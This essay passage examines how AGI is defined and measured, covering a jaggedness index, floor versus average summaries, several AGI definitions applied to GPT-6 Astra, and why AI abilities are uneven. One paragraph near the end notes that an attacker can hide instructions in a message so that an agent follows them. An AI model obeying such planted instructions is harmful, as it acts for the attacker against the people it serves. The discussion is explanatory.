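The ARC standard deviation is also the wrong one, because the formula needs the spread across people and the 22.8 points in the table are the spread across puzzles, which reflects differences in difficulty. LeGris and colleagues report that 33.8% of participants solved every one of the harder puzzles they tried, while 16.7% solved none. These figures imply a standard deviation of at least 33 points across people, although some of that spread is luck, since each person had only five puzzles. Dividing by 33 instead of 22.8 would move Gemini 2.5 Pro from −1.02 to about −0.7.

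Morris and colleagues also translate −1.02 into roughly the bottom 16% of people by assuming that human scores follow a bell curve, but these scores clearly don't. A model that solves 41% of the puzzles does better than the sixth of participants who solved none, and presumably better than those who solved one in five of the puzzles.

Another problem is that test scores have a ceiling. Full marks give a $z$ of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on the AIME, so the next model could gain at most about half a standard deviation on that test, but it had plenty of room to improve on ARC-AGI-1. Some of the apparent smoothing therefore comes from the AIME's ceiling. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a $J$ of 0.47, whatever its real strengths were.

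Clipping has the same effect by design. Suppose a model scores +3 in one ability and 0 in four others, giving it a $J$ of 1.2. If the highest score rose to +10, $J$ would rise to 4 without clipping but stay at 1.2 with it. Morris and colleagues admit that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people, which would put it at about 2.3 or 3.1. That would make the ceiling easier to interpret, but the index would still treat a model slightly better than nearly everyone the same as one far better than everyone.

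$J$ also does not depend on which abilities are strong or weak. If the spike at +3 moves from writing poetry to breaking into computer systems, $J$ stays at 1.2, because the formula treats all tasks alike. The profile would show the change, so anyone who hopes to use the index for safety, as Morris and colleagues do, needs the profile too.

### Weakest, average or strongest

$J$ measures unevenness, not level. Measuring level requires another rule, and the obvious candidates are the floor (the weakest relevant ability), the average and the peak (the strongest). These rules often disagree. If one system scores −1 in one ability and +2 in another, and a second scores 0 in both, the second has the higher floor but the first has the higher average and peak. All three rules are guaranteed to rank two systems the same way only if one system is clearly ahead in every ability.

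An average lets strengths offset weaknesses, which is only sometimes reasonable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies from task to task and users can't tell where it will fail. AI Impacts raises a similar worry about measuring a machine by its overall value. By that measure, a microscope might count as superhuman, since companies already pay more for some machines than for a person.

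A compromise comes from Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, who uses a family of averages with an adjustable penalty for weakness. For scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ it is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores reduce the result more. At $p=0$ it becomes the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores), and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the weakest score. Fourati applies $M_p$ to ten scores that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had published for GPT-4 and GPT-5, on a scale where 100% stands for human level. GPT-5 gets 58% by the ordinary average and 16% by the geometric mean. Fourati prefers the mean of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%. GPT-4 gets 27%, 0% and 7% on the same three measures.

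The argument for penalising weakness is that abilities depend on one another. A person with a very poor working memory can't reason well about anything complicated, and Fourati expects the same of machines. But the exact numbers deserve little trust. GPT-5 scored zero at storing long-term memories, and the geometric mean of any list with a zero in it is zero. Fourati gets 16% only because he replaces the zero with one millionth. Using one thousandth would have roughly doubled the result.

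Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the model version. This is weak support, because two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

The strict floor avoids such arbitrary constants, but Fourati calls it "too sparse to be practical", because it rises only when the weakest ability improves. On these ten scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a floor of zero, despite more than two years of progress between them. The floor also depends heavily on the length of the list, because adding a task can lower it but never raise it. A system's floor across 14,000 occupational skills may reflect one odd skill that no one cares about. AI Impacts gives the example of a few diners who insist on a human waiter, which would prevent AI from fully competing for the job but make little practical difference.

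A softer floor avoids most of this. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines one as the highest score that a system reaches on all but a small fraction $\delta$ of tasks. If $\delta$ is 5%, the worst 5% of tasks can't determine the result, but a system that fails a third of the tasks still scores low. Someone still has to choose $\delta$, and it would be a mistake to make it large enough to exclude something essential, such as memory.

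The best summary depends on its purpose. An employer who wants to replace a worker outright needs to know the AI's floor across that worker's tasks. An employer who can give the tasks the AI does badly to a colleague can accept a low floor. The peak is useless as a measure of general level, as the pocket calculator example shows, but it matters a great deal to anyone worried about the harm a single ability could do.

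### Five abilities and three dates

AI can reach human level at different abilities years apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose a line of AI systems has five abilities, which today stand at −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 human standard deviations relative to the human average, and each rises by one standard deviation a year. An ability that stands at $a_i$ today and rises by $r$ a year reaches the human average after $-a_i/r$ years, where a negative answer means it already has.

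| | Floor | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Today | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| In two years | 0 | +2 | +4 |

The strongest ability crossed human level two years ago, the average crosses it today, and the weakest ability will cross it in two years. Three people who each used a different one of these summaries could agree on every measurement and still disagree by up to four years about when AI becomes human-level.

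By the last of these dates, the other abilities are at +1, +2, +3 and +4. If human scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 30,000 is at +4 or above. So the first system to be human-level at everything matches an ordinary person at one ability and is far better than almost everyone at another. Grace made this argument in 2015, and AI Impacts says such a system may seem "very super-human".

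The conclusion also holds under a looser definition. Genewein and colleagues require only that an AGI match the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they still expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. In the invented case, three of the five abilities are already at or above the human average, which counts as "most", and the strongest is at +2.

Faster progress wouldn't change this. If every ability rose by two standard deviations a year, the weakest would cross in one year instead of two, but the strongest would still be at +4 by then. The outcome depends on how fast the weakest ability rises relative to the others. If it rose by two a year while the rest rose by one, all five would have crossed after a year, with the strongest at +3. If it rose by only half a standard deviation a year while the rest still rose by one, it would take four years to cross, and the strongest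 would be at +6.

Real abilities don't improve at a steady pace, and there are more than five of them. But the conclusion depends only on the abilities still being at different levels when the last one reaches human level.

The jaggedness index would be a poor guide to whether that was happening. In the invented case, the abilities always stay the same distance apart, so $J$ stays at 1.41 without clipping. With scores clipped at ±3, $J$ falls to 1.17 in two years and 0.40 in four, which makes the system look smoother even though its abilities are as far apart as before.

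### Is "human" a fixed point of comparison?

Majumdar argues that there is no fixed human average, although all of the above assumes one, because people vary with culture, education and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to use or how to weight them. He adds that people aren't general either, because they are good mainly at what their surroundings have prepared them for. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't define anything.

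The first half of this is right, but the conclusion is too strong. A sociological comparison can be exact once someone has stated the people, tasks and conditions, as "taller than the average Dutch adult" is. Majumdar's own framework likewise gives a claim of generality a definite meaning relative to a set of tasks, their relative frequency, a measure of success and a budget of resources, and no meaning without them.

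He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. If the test is a pass mark on the share of tasks at which a system succeeds, this can happen only to a system that was already close to the mark, because changing one task in a hundred changes that share by at most one percentage point. The strict floor is far more fragile because a single new task can make a system fail it, which is another reason to prefer the softer version.

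A harder problem is that the human baseline moves. Genewein and colleagues note that people become more capable with better technology and education. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Suppose, in the invented case, that AI tools raise the human average by half a standard deviation a year. AI then gains on people half as fast, and its weakest ability takes four years to cross the human baseline instead of two. If people improved as quickly as AI, that ability would never cross it, however capable AI became.

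Genewein and colleagues fix the human baseline to a date. They place AGI at roughly the median performance of individual people today. To count as superintelligence, a system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A fixed baseline is useful for measuring how far AI has come, but less useful for predicting whether employers will still want people, because the people they could hire will have the newest tools.

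Another LessWrong page, *relative ability*, suggests that it might be best to avoid the term "human-level" entirely because it so often derails the conversation. In *taboo human level intelligence*, an exchange on the same site, one participant objects that the phrase suggests a single dimension with a threshold where everything changes. Another replies that the phrase is still useful for systems that are neither obviously below people nor obviously above them, but concedes that such systems may never exist, because AI could go straight from being plainly worse in some respects and better in others to being better at everything.

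That last step makes the floor worth keeping as a marker. It doesn't need a precise date. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that there was no exact day on which computers began to play human-level chess, but that time had clearly passed once they could crush the world champion. A floor above the human average would be a similar sign that AI had passed human level on a whole list of abilities. The different summaries would also agree at that point. On a scale like Fourati's, where scores are capped at 100% for human level, every average in his family reaches 100% at the same moment, when the last ability does.

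The drawback of using the floor is that it gives a late date. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies. In the invented case, every other ability passes the human average at least a year before the floor does. Ignoring the weakest of the five abilities brings the date forward by only one year, and at that earlier date the strongest is already at +3.

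## Do the current definitions of AGI agree on whether it has arrived?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI's creation would probably date from "about this time, and I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution on the same day.

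Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Huang had already made the claim in March, Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* He pointed to the success of the agent software OpenClaw at the time, and later called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Brockman reshared Huang's September post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Both men's commercial interest in the claim doesn't make it false, but nobody can check it without first choosing a definition.

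### A score out of 100

The most detailed definition is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines an AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models. Fourati uses the paper's scores to calculate alternative averages.

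To turn this into a test, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of test scores that rise and fall together across people. They derive ten domains from the theory, give each one 10 points, and divide those points among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. They specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Under their definition, a system with all 100 points is an AGI.

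| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
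| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

(Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, a point higher than this total.)

GPT-5 can score 57 despite a zero in long-term memory storage because the total is a plain sum. A zero in one domain takes ten points off the total, however much the other abilities depend on that domain, so a system with perfect scores in everything except memory storage would get 90. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. That comparison supports looking at the lowest domain score, although their headline number is an average.

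Memory storage here means keeping new information from recent experience. Tasks include naming someone the system met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of the domain, which cover associations, the gist of stories and events, and exact recall.

The scores are uneven within domains too. GPT-5 gets six points for auditory processing, four for recognising speech and two for its own voice. It gets none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. In memory retrieval, it gets four of the six points for producing ideas fluently but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

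The limit of ten points per domain hides superhuman strengths, as clipping does in the jaggedness index. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on FrontierMath's hardest tier a year later would add no points. The limit is reasonable if the aim is to find out what AI still lacks compared with an educated adult.

The human standard is also higher than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension, and that a college degree is not enough. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean it has 57% of a typical graduate's abilities. The researchers acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and that different graders could reach different scores. Another problem is that the definition borrows a theory built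 on differences between people. An ability that everyone has to the same degree would not show up in factor analysis, but an AI might still lack it.

### When a strength hides a weakness

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term *capability contortions* for workarounds that rely on a system's strong ability to make up for a weak one. In their main example, a model that cannot store what happened last week can still read a very large amount of text at once, so users or the surrounding software give it the relevant history again each session, and it appears to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and does not scale to work that requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

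Internet search is their other example. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up, which improves its answers but hides its poor recall. Search also hides the model's lack of a private, growing memory of its own past work, which a search engine cannot supply.

People use workarounds too. Someone with a bad memory may keep very good notes, and an employer may never notice. But a workaround can fail when a task becomes too demanding for it, and anyone who has seen only the successes will overestimate the system. The evidence from 2026 is mixed on how soon that happens. Models can work on long specifications for up to a dozen hours despite having no lasting memory, but the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied lost track of their instructions within six days.

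### Percentiles instead of points

Google DeepMind's first definition, *Levels of AGI* (2023), separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can handle, and sorts systems into levels. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, DeepMind's paper puts leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". The next level, "Competent AGI", is closest to what most people had meant by the term, and no public system had reached it at the time. The rating is too old to show where Astra belongs.

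*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by DeepMind researchers, proposes a more specific procedure and lists ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

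An evaluator would test the system on private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system would get a percentile for each faculty, which is the share of the sample it beats. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median on even one faculty to struggle in some real situations, and a system above the median on all ten to do well in many. They do not say that either result marks the arrival of AGI. They want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, even about a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty.

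Most people could not beat the median on all ten faculties. If scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in $2^{10}=1024$ would do so. Human abilities are positively correlated, which raises the share. If the scores follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the share of people above the median on all $n$ faculties is exactly $1/(n+1)$, or one in eleven for ten faculties. An AI could therefore fail this test and still have a better set of scores than most people in the sample.

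The procedure cannot yet be used to judge any AI system. Burnell and colleagues show only hypothetical profiles, and they say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They criticise earlier proposals, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people, but they have not yet produced their own.

The two approaches also treat workarounds differently. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate a whole system with its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the software around it and because people will use the whole system. They accept the drawback that a model may seem more intelligent in better software. Under this approach, a built-in notebook could earn full credit, though Hendrycks and colleagues would regard it as a contortion.

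### Paid work and quick learning

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. How a system does the work is irrelevant, so an awkward method doesn't disqualify it if the result is good enough. But "most" could refer to kinds of tasks, hours or wages, and the definition makes no exception for physical work.

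Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "replacement AI", a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also reject profit as a criterion for AGI, since the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered such a criterion, which would count a system as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit.

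OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra meets its Charter's definition of AGI, according to Business Standard. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop computer work, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps, Astra scored only 41.4%. These results show progress towards autonomy, but they don't compare Astra with human workers. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no Astra result on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks, which would have been more relevant. When Epoch AI researcher Hong tried a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on her organisation's work, it did not meet the standard for an employee.

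Chollet and the ARC Prize foundation, which he co-founded, focus less on what a system can already do than on how it learns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that people can, as efficiently as they can. A model that had memorised all human knowledge but needed a million examples to learn a new card game would not count as AGI under this definition.

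Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors propose replacing the idea of AGI with speed of adaptation. Speed comes in degrees, so researchers could use it to rank systems but could not give a date of arrival without adding a threshold.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's attempt to measure learning directly. Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions, so the player must explore it, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. About 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, and ARC Prize scores AI systems on efficiency as well as success.

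In April 2026, even the best models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% on a second one. The difference between Astra's two scores came from its *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and its task.

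In the standard harness, the model loses its internal reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it writes. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

Switching to the Provider Adapter had a larger effect than extra thinking. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098, presumably because the model did not have to work things out again. Oddly, Astra scored higher in the standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). The standard score may depend partly on how well the model writes notes for itself, as well as on how well it learns the games.

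OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the company switched on the same two features, although no leading model had got past the first level in the official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's score as 38.3% with the features and 7.8% in the official harness. (OpenAI's word "tripled" implies a starting score nearer 13%, so these two figures may not come from the same set of games.)

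Chollet replied that a harness is unfair if it is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if testers report them and their cost. The 99.9% is legitimate by that rule. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on. Heavy prompt optimisation, to which some researchers mentioned by Live Science attribute Astra's record scores, therefore does not describe the adapter very well.

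The right score depends on the question. Only the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, and there Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. TNW admits that its launch coverage wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players remembered their reasoning between moves. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

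ARC Prize accepts that Astra has passed human parity by this measure of efficiency and calls it a step change in what leading models can do, but does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of life has neither. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. TNW quotes Mike Knoop, one of its founders, as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Chollet nevertheless said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

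### Applying the definitions to Astra

Aguilera Briones took a simplified claim, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on stages of capability, human psychological tests or efficient learning, and was undecided under economic definitions because there was no evidence of AI replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The same exercise for Astra gives a slightly different result.

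| Definition | What would count as arrival | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | All 100 points in ten domains | Not unless it can store long-term memories |
| Burnell and colleagues | No official line; above the human median on all ten faculties is a natural candidate | Unknown, because some of the tests don't exist |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Doubtful on the evidence from office tasks |
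| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Yes for one kind of game, unproven elsewhere |
| LeCun and co-authors | No threshold | No verdict |

Astra's best result barely affects the first row. ARC-AGI-3 most directly tests induction, planning and adapting to feedback, which Hendrycks and colleagues classify as on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 was only three points short of full marks in that domain, and gaining them would have raised its total from 57 to 60. Astra could have gained more from better vision or working memory, but a system can saturate a leading test of learning and still be far from AGI by another definition.

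The AGI Society considered a much longer list of tests, from Turing's imitation game to Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. It found evidence for Astra on several of the abilities researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence, but Astra had not been tested directly on others. The evidence for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. The AGI Society concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

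### The case that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a *Nature* comment in February 2026 that AI had already reached human level. The case is stronger now than it was then, and a good argument for it draws on how people use the word "intelligent". Someone with severe amnesia cannot store new memories, yet few would deny that they have general intelligence. People who are blind or cannot do algebra have it too. So a score of zero for memory storage should not automatically disqualify a machine either.

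The defender can then point to breadth. Astra solves research-level mathematics problems, operates a desktop computer and writes software, without a separate system for each. Its performance on ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to explain by the old objection that such models only repeat patterns from their training data, because the games are new to the model and it has to discover the rules. Astra learned them with fewer actions than the median successful person.

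Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of raising the threshold for AGI towards superintelligence. It mainly criticises Marcus, who co-wrote the definition with Hendrycks but answered Huang with a different list of ten tasks. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed the list for a bet, and would take success at eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality. Marcus says that Astra succeeds at one or two, but Forrester argues that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

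The complaint is partly justified. ARC Prize wants its next benchmarks to cover open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, which very few people could do, even though its definition requires only skills that humans can acquire. But Marcus's switch makes little difference to the verdict, because Astra would also fail the earlier definition unless it had acquired the memory that GPT-5 lacked.

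The argument from amnesia is harder to answer, but it shows only that a mind can be general despite a serious gap. Such a mind may still be unable to do what a typical adult does, and people with severe amnesia usually need a great deal of help with daily life. Someone who wants to know whether AI can replace an employee is asking whether it can do what a typical adult does.

Marcus objects mainly to the evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the *Nature* comment in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model a genuine advance and is pleased that it builds symbolic models of the games. He says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems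 on open-ended tasks. The studies of open-ended research support him, as do Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2, though less strongly.

Astra's launch also gives some reason to distrust benchmarks. A Fortune reporter compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered figures. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and soon back. According to TNW, a researcher at Snorkel AI said that such figures routinely shift just before a launch, so the changes may have been due to haste. The changes do not affect the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which ARC Prize measured itself. Independent ratings also disagreed, with Epoch AI's index putting Astra clearly first and Artificial Analysis giving it the same overall score as its predecessor, as Pixel Magazine reports.

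### Facts and words

Even if everyone accepted all these scores, they would still disagree about whether AGI requires all human abilities or only most of them, whether "human" means a typical adult or someone highly proficient, and whether physical skills count. More experiments could not settle these disputes, because they are about what to call a system whose abilities everyone already agrees on. Someone who wants to know whether Astra can do a particular job can ignore them.

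Other disagreements are factual. Marcus predicts that Astra will often fail at open-ended work, and Brockman's optimism would be hard to defend if it did. Someone could test this by giving Astra and competent professionals the same unfamiliar projects for several weeks and having the results graded blind. Whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work is also a factual question once someone specifies how to count the work, although a thorough answer would be very expensive. That question concerns Astra alone. The AGI Society notes that a different, more capable OpenAI model produced the proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, and that this success is not evidence of what Astra can do.

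Memory involves both kinds of disagreement. Anyone can check whether a system can use on Friday what it learned on Monday. If it succeeds only because its software saved some notes, Burnell and colleagues could give it credit, while Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect a contortion. But the part of their objection that matters in practice is testable, because they predict that such substitutes will fail when the work goes on for weeks.

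We may not need to decide whether AGI has arrived to judge how dangerous AI is. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some strategically important types of AI can arrive before AGI. They define "cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, as a system that can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids.

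## Why are AI abilities uneven, and will they even out?

AI abilities are uneven mostly because training is much easier for some kinds of work than for others. The causes of this unevenness, and how closely abilities improve together, determine whether an ability such as cyber-attack could arrive well before AGI.

### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzle

Aatish Bhatia built a small language model that shows how training alone can produce uneven abilities (*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, 2026). Its only task is the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order.

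Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a string of symbols. The first 16 give the starting board, each later symbol names the tile that moves, and a full stop means the puzzle is solved. He scrambled a million boards at random, solved them with a conventional algorithm, and used only the resulting strings to train a GPT (the type of neural network behind ChatGPT) to predict the next symbol.

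It then solved 99.9% of 3,000 unseen, randomly scrambled boards. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It failed in the same way on a board already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

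This happens because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would probably include none. Every training solution passes through a nearly solved position before it ends, so the training data included the last move a million times, but always after a list of earlier moves and almost certainly never from a starting board. A person would see the same position in both cases, but the model receives two very different strings of symbols.

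Bhatia points out that human learners show the opposite pattern and fail on the hard puzzles. An AI's abilities look strange to us when a task is easy for people but rare in the training data, or hard for people but common in the data.

Commercial models learn from far more varied data, so the toy model exaggerates the problem. Adding some nearly solved boards to its training data would probably fix this failure. But someone would have to notice the gap first, and nobody can list all the gaps in a general-purpose model's training data.

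### Why some work is harder to train for

After a model has learned to imitate text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. If a computer can check the answers, developers can do this on an enormous scale without paying people to mark them. *DyJR* (2026) calls this method a cornerstone of better reasoning in fields with objective answers, such as mathematics and coding.

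In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner gives the difficulty of scoring some tasks as one reason to expect AI to stay uneven. A business strategy can't be scored quickly, because it may take years to find out whether it worked. Her more everyday example is planning a child's summer, with camps that run for different lengths of time, have mixed reviews and may or may not include the child's friends. This isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to define a reward for training AI to do it.

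The same cause distorts benchmark averages, which give too much weight to the work that AI is best at. METR notes that nearly all benchmark tasks take few resources to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) offers a theoretical model in which training effort is limited, so improving one ability leaves less effort for the others unless they overlap.

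Other work depends on context that is hard to put into a prompt. Toner's ideal case for a language model is a code base, because it is all text and a user can paste it in. She contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several clumsy web portals, recognise which guidance documents are out of date, know whom to ask for an exception, and stay on good terms with those people so that they will help. Toner suspects that a model built to handle all this would work only for Georgetown.

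A new employee would gradually learn these things, but a language model doesn't permanently learn from the work it does. Mollick's One Useful Thing essay *The Shape of AI* calls this a major source of jaggedness. AI companies are trying to solve it. If they succeed, the problem of context would also shrink, because a system that learned on the job could pick up unwritten rules.

In some settings, people actively try to make the AI fail. Its average performance is then a poor guide to its reliability, because they can look for its weakest point. A scientist analysing her own data has no such opponent, but if a company's agent reads messages from strangers, an attacker can hide instructions in a message and the agent may follow them. Toner thinks such attacks are already slowing the use of agents, and she expects large differences between industries.

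Finally, some work is physical. Robots can already mix certain materials and measure their properties, but Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop and, when they don't quite work, builds new ones. A senior scientist in his laboratory could have advised him over a video call, so the advice would count as a "cognitive" task by a common definition. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI giving equally good advice without decades of hands-on experience. If she is right, a lack of physical experience also makes AI worse at some desk work.

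### How one gap can hold up a whole job

A job usually needs all its parts done, so a small gap in an AI's abilities can keep it from doing the whole job. In one of Mollick's examples, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of the medical evidence on a question. The work took two days instead of about 12 work-years, and the model was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data. A human expert still had to handle these cases, though they made up less than 1% of the errors.

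Both of those gaps seem to come from limited access more than limited ability. Other bottlenecks have nothing to do with the AI. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, doctors would still have to recruit patients for trials and wait for the results.

Mollick also thinks bottlenecks make progress look sudden. He calls such a bottleneck a *reverse salient*, the historian Thomas Hughes's term for a single problem that holds back a whole technical system. AI models could summarise a book before they could make attractive slides about it, because they had to write code to produce the slides. Once Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro could draw legible text, Google's NotebookLM could produce each slide as a picture.

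So if AI keeps failing at a job, that is weak evidence that it is far from doing it, because it may lack only one of the abilities the job requires. Developers also have a strong incentive to work on that missing ability.

### How closely do abilities rise together?

All these causes make abilities uneven, but a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

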